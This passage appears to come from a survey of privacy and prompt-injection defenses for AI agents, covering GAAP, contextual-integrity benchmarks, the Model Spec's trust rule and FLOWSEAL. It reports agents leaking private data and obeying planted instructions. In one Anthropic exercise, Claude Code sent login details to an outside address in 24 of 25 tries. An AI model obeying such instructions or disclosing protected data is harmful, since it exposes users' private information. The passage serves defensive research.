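The tests were too different for a ranking, but they don't support treating a person as the safe choice and a model as the risky one. In the test closest to labeling, shown in the last row, the model read each tool's description and decided what the tool could do. The errors in that row are those that would follow if the user had banned that kind of action. Sending the model's least confident answers to a person reduced misses only from 14% to 11%, because the model made most of its mistakes confidently.

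### GAAP asks once and remembers

*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes GAAP, a system for personal assistants that asks the user about disclosures and stores the answers. It is designed so that nobody has to decide beforehand how secret anything is. GAAP labels each piece of data with its name, such as "date of birth", or its source, such as a file's location. The agent writes its plan as a small program, and GAAP tracks these labels through the program.

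Before each tool call, GAAP checks whether the user has allowed the data involved to go to the recipient. If it finds no saved answer, it pauses and asks the user, for example, whether the contents of a certain file may go to a certain email address. It saves the answer unless the user chooses "just once". GAAP also records everything it discloses. If an airline received a passport number last week, GAAP treats a confirmation from the airline today as possibly containing that number.

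When a permission is missing, GAAP therefore asks the user instead of refusing. How useful the question is depends on whether someone has described the tools. Without a description, GAAP assumes the worst, that a service may return anything it has ever received and that all its recipients are the same. The user might then have to decide whether to share every file with everyone reachable by email, a request Stanley and colleagues call unreasonable. The only sensible answer is no, so a strict default can make questions worse as well as more frequent.

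Across 100 tasks, GAAP asked 1.5 questions per task, compared with 3.8 when it didn't store the answers. Because a model had written 80 of the tasks as variations on the other 20, answers were unusually easy to reuse. The researchers supplied most answers from a prepared list, so the test doesn't show how well tired users would answer.

None of the seven kinds of attack tested against GAAP extracted data without permission. An agent using GAAP completed two fewer of the paper's own 20 tasks than an unprotected agent. It was slow, though, averaging 188 seconds per task on two other benchmarks, compared with 28 without protection. GAAP also protects only secrecy, so a planted instruction could still make the agent delete something.

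Stored answers can go out of date. If a user allowed `feedback.txt` to go to a contractor and a colleague later pasted salaries into the file by hand, the old permission would still apply, because GAAP identifies the file by its location.

### Whether a disclosure fits its setting

A model could answer more of these questions itself if it could tell which disclosures are proper. The leading account of proper disclosure is contextual integrity, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. On this view, sharing information is acceptable if it fits the norms of the setting in which the information was first shared. In an example from *Loose Lips* (2026), a patient expects a physician to see their medical data but would object if a bank's loan officer saw it.

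Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026), in *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, describe each disclosure by five things: who sends the information, whom it is about, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the condition under which it may be shared. In their example, an online marketplace's delivery team may ask for a buyer's home address after a purchase, but the marketing team may not, even though the purchase requires an address. A courier chatting about laptops may not ask for it either, because nobody in that conversation needs a delivery.

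Any fixed label has this problem. A reader list can include the delivery team and leave out marketing, but it doesn't record that the team may have the address only after a sale. The label "this user only" is right except when the buyer wants the laptop delivered, because the delivery team then needs the address.

Ebead and colleagues tested both kinds of mistake in simulated conversations, with one model playing a person who holds private information and another trying to get it. In the basic setup, the holder always disclosed the information when there was a need and the asker had a relevant role, and never did when both were missing. More of the mistakes came when the need was real but the wrong person was asking. Because the models were playing people with invented memories, the results show what models have learned about social norms more than how a working assistant behaves.

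Assistants do much worse when the information turns up in the middle of a job. In one task from *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a recruiter asks an agent to send a hiring manager an update on a candidate, and the agent includes the candidate's background check. The paper tested 12 agents on 936 tasks. They disclosed something improper in 32.5% to 94.4% of the tasks, depending on the agent, and each completed at least 93.8%. These rates don't represent everyday use, because Guo and colleagues kept only tasks that had already made a test agent leak. Every task could be completed without the protected information, though, and running each task five times raised the share with at least one leak by 4 to 19 percentage points.

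The agents were best at protecting obvious secrets, leaking on average 17.1% of credit card details but 84.7% of personal preferences. This is a problem for using a model to label content. Pattern detectors such as Purview's can already find card numbers, so a model's judgment is most useful for ordinary prose, where these agents were weakest.

Test results conflict on whether a more discreet agent has to be less helpful. *CI-Work* (2026), a test of office tasks, found improper disclosures in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases, depending on the model, and models that passed on more of the necessary information also tended to leak more. In *Capable but Careless* (2026), 12 of 15 agents leaked in more than half the scenarios, but countermeasures that needed no retraining reduced leaks by 33 to 36 points and raised usefulness by 16 to 23. The trade-off may therefore result more from how current agents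 work than from discretion itself.

Training can help too. CIMemories, a benchmark from 2025, gives a model a store of facts about a user and tasks such as applying for a loan, where only some of the facts are appropriate to share. *It Takes Two* (2026) used training to cut the share of protected facts that a small model improperly revealed at some point over 48 tasks from about 26% to below 5%. Training for other purposes can undo this improvement. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that a model trained to be more helpful may mention an inheritance dispute in a visa application. A company that adapts a model to its own work would have to test again whether the model reveals facts it shouldn't.

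### Training the model to distrust what it reads

Developers have tried to build a strict default for trust into the model itself. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, gives quoted text and tool outputs no authority by default. The model should treat an instruction in an email as information, which it may report but shouldn't obey. The user can still delegate authority, such as by asking the agent to carry out the to-do list in a file.

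This rule avoids many of the drawbacks of a strict label because a model can try to tell wanted instructions from planted ones, which the label checks in the AgentDojo banking tasks could not do. But training only makes a forbidden payment less likely, while those checks block it.

The size of this reduction varies widely. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark by the company Gray Swan, attackers got past Claude Opus 4.7 in roughly 0.1% of single attempts, and in 5% to 6% of cases when they could adapt and try 100 times. Anyone who can email an agent can make that many attempts.

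Anthropic also commissioned a comparison from another firm, Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each. Without added safeguards, planted instructions succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against recent Claude models and 19.03% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With each company's automatic reviewer turned on, the rates fell to zero and 5.83%, respectively. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, and OpenAI had updated its reviewer by the time the results appeared. Still, a gap this large suggests that writing down a rule does little to determine how reliably a model follows it.

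The rule also depends on knowing where text came from. In an exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher talked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that included, among routine setup steps, an instruction to send login details to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 tries. Because the employee had entered the prompt, it carried the user's full authority, so a default for unlabeled text would not have applied. A secrecy label on the login details could have stopped Claude from sending them.

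### When the text misleads the judge

The main objection to letting a model assign labels is that an attacker may have written the text it reads. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* argues more broadly that if a model decides what may be disclosed while reading a conversation that an attacker controls, the attacker can target that decision. One defense in the paper gave the agent a strict procedure for obtaining consent. The agent leaked at most 3% of protected items under the attacks the defense was designed for, but 44% to 76% when the attacker made the disclosure look like ordinary shared work. In those cases the model never detected a request for information, so it never began the procedure.

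The objection is weaker for secrecy if a model labels each file separately and in advance. The person who typed a payroll file, for example, has no reason to disguise it, and an outsider who wants to read it can't edit it.

One reply is to let a model tighten labels but never loosen them. A company could label every unlabeled file "inside the company" and have a model move anything resembling a salary list to "this user only". Someone who fools the model then gets no more access than the starting label allows. Purview's content detection works much like this. But the company still has to choose the starting label, and if it chooses the strictest one, the model has nothing to tighten and can't remove any needless blocks.

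Another reply is to use a separate model that has no tools, as FIDES does for summaries. This protects less when the model's answer is the label, because the attacker then only needs the model to answer wrongly.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* describes a system, FLOWSEAL, meant to make that answer harder to corrupt. It uses the register of sensitive records and permitted readers described earlier. Ordinary code intercepts every outgoing message, regardless of the agent's reasoning, then delivers those to approved recipients and blocks those to banned ones. If a recipient is on neither list, a separate model compares the message with the protected records the agent may have drawn on and returns only "safe" or "blocked". This model never sees the conversation, in which someone might have argued for the disclosure.

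The paper also tried replacing this model with a fixed rule, which makes it one of the few direct comparisons between inference and a default:

| Rule for recipients on neither list | Protected items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Always block | 1.3% | 0% |
| Always allow | 24.9% | 79.4% |
| Let the separate model decide | 0.5% | 72.4% |

The model clearly did better than either default, and the small difference in leaks between it and "always block" is probably chance. The zero is harsher than a real company should expect, because every recipient in the test was unknown and the people who could have given permission ignored all requests. FLOWSEAL also made the opposite mistake, delivering only 32.7% of the records it should have when the owner was willing to consent, while four other defenses delivered 61% to 86%.

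FLOWSEAL is permissive by default when a label is missing. If nobody has registered a record and no existing access list covers it, the checking model has nothing to compare the message with, so the record's contents can be sent.

Anthropic protects Claude Code's reviewing model from misleading text by withholding the results of tool calls and the agent's own explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision. The model still sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but it can't determine whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up. A provenance label would fill that gap, because code could report that the number came from the company's job list without passing on any text written by an outsider.

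The remaining reply is to let models tighten labels freely but require a person to loosen them. GAAP has a similar rule for secrecy: only the user can permit a new disclosure. People would again have to handle approvals, which they tend to do badly, but there may be far fewer of them. If known sources and automatic tightening settled 19 of every 20 unlabeled items, the user in the earlier example would answer two or three questions instead of 50 over 25 tasks. Kolluri and colleagues' endorsements similarly replace ten approvals with one.

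The text can fool a person too, as it fooled the employee at Anthropic. It would help if the question showed who sent the item, who can edit it and who would receive the result, since these are harder to fake than a reassuring paragraph.
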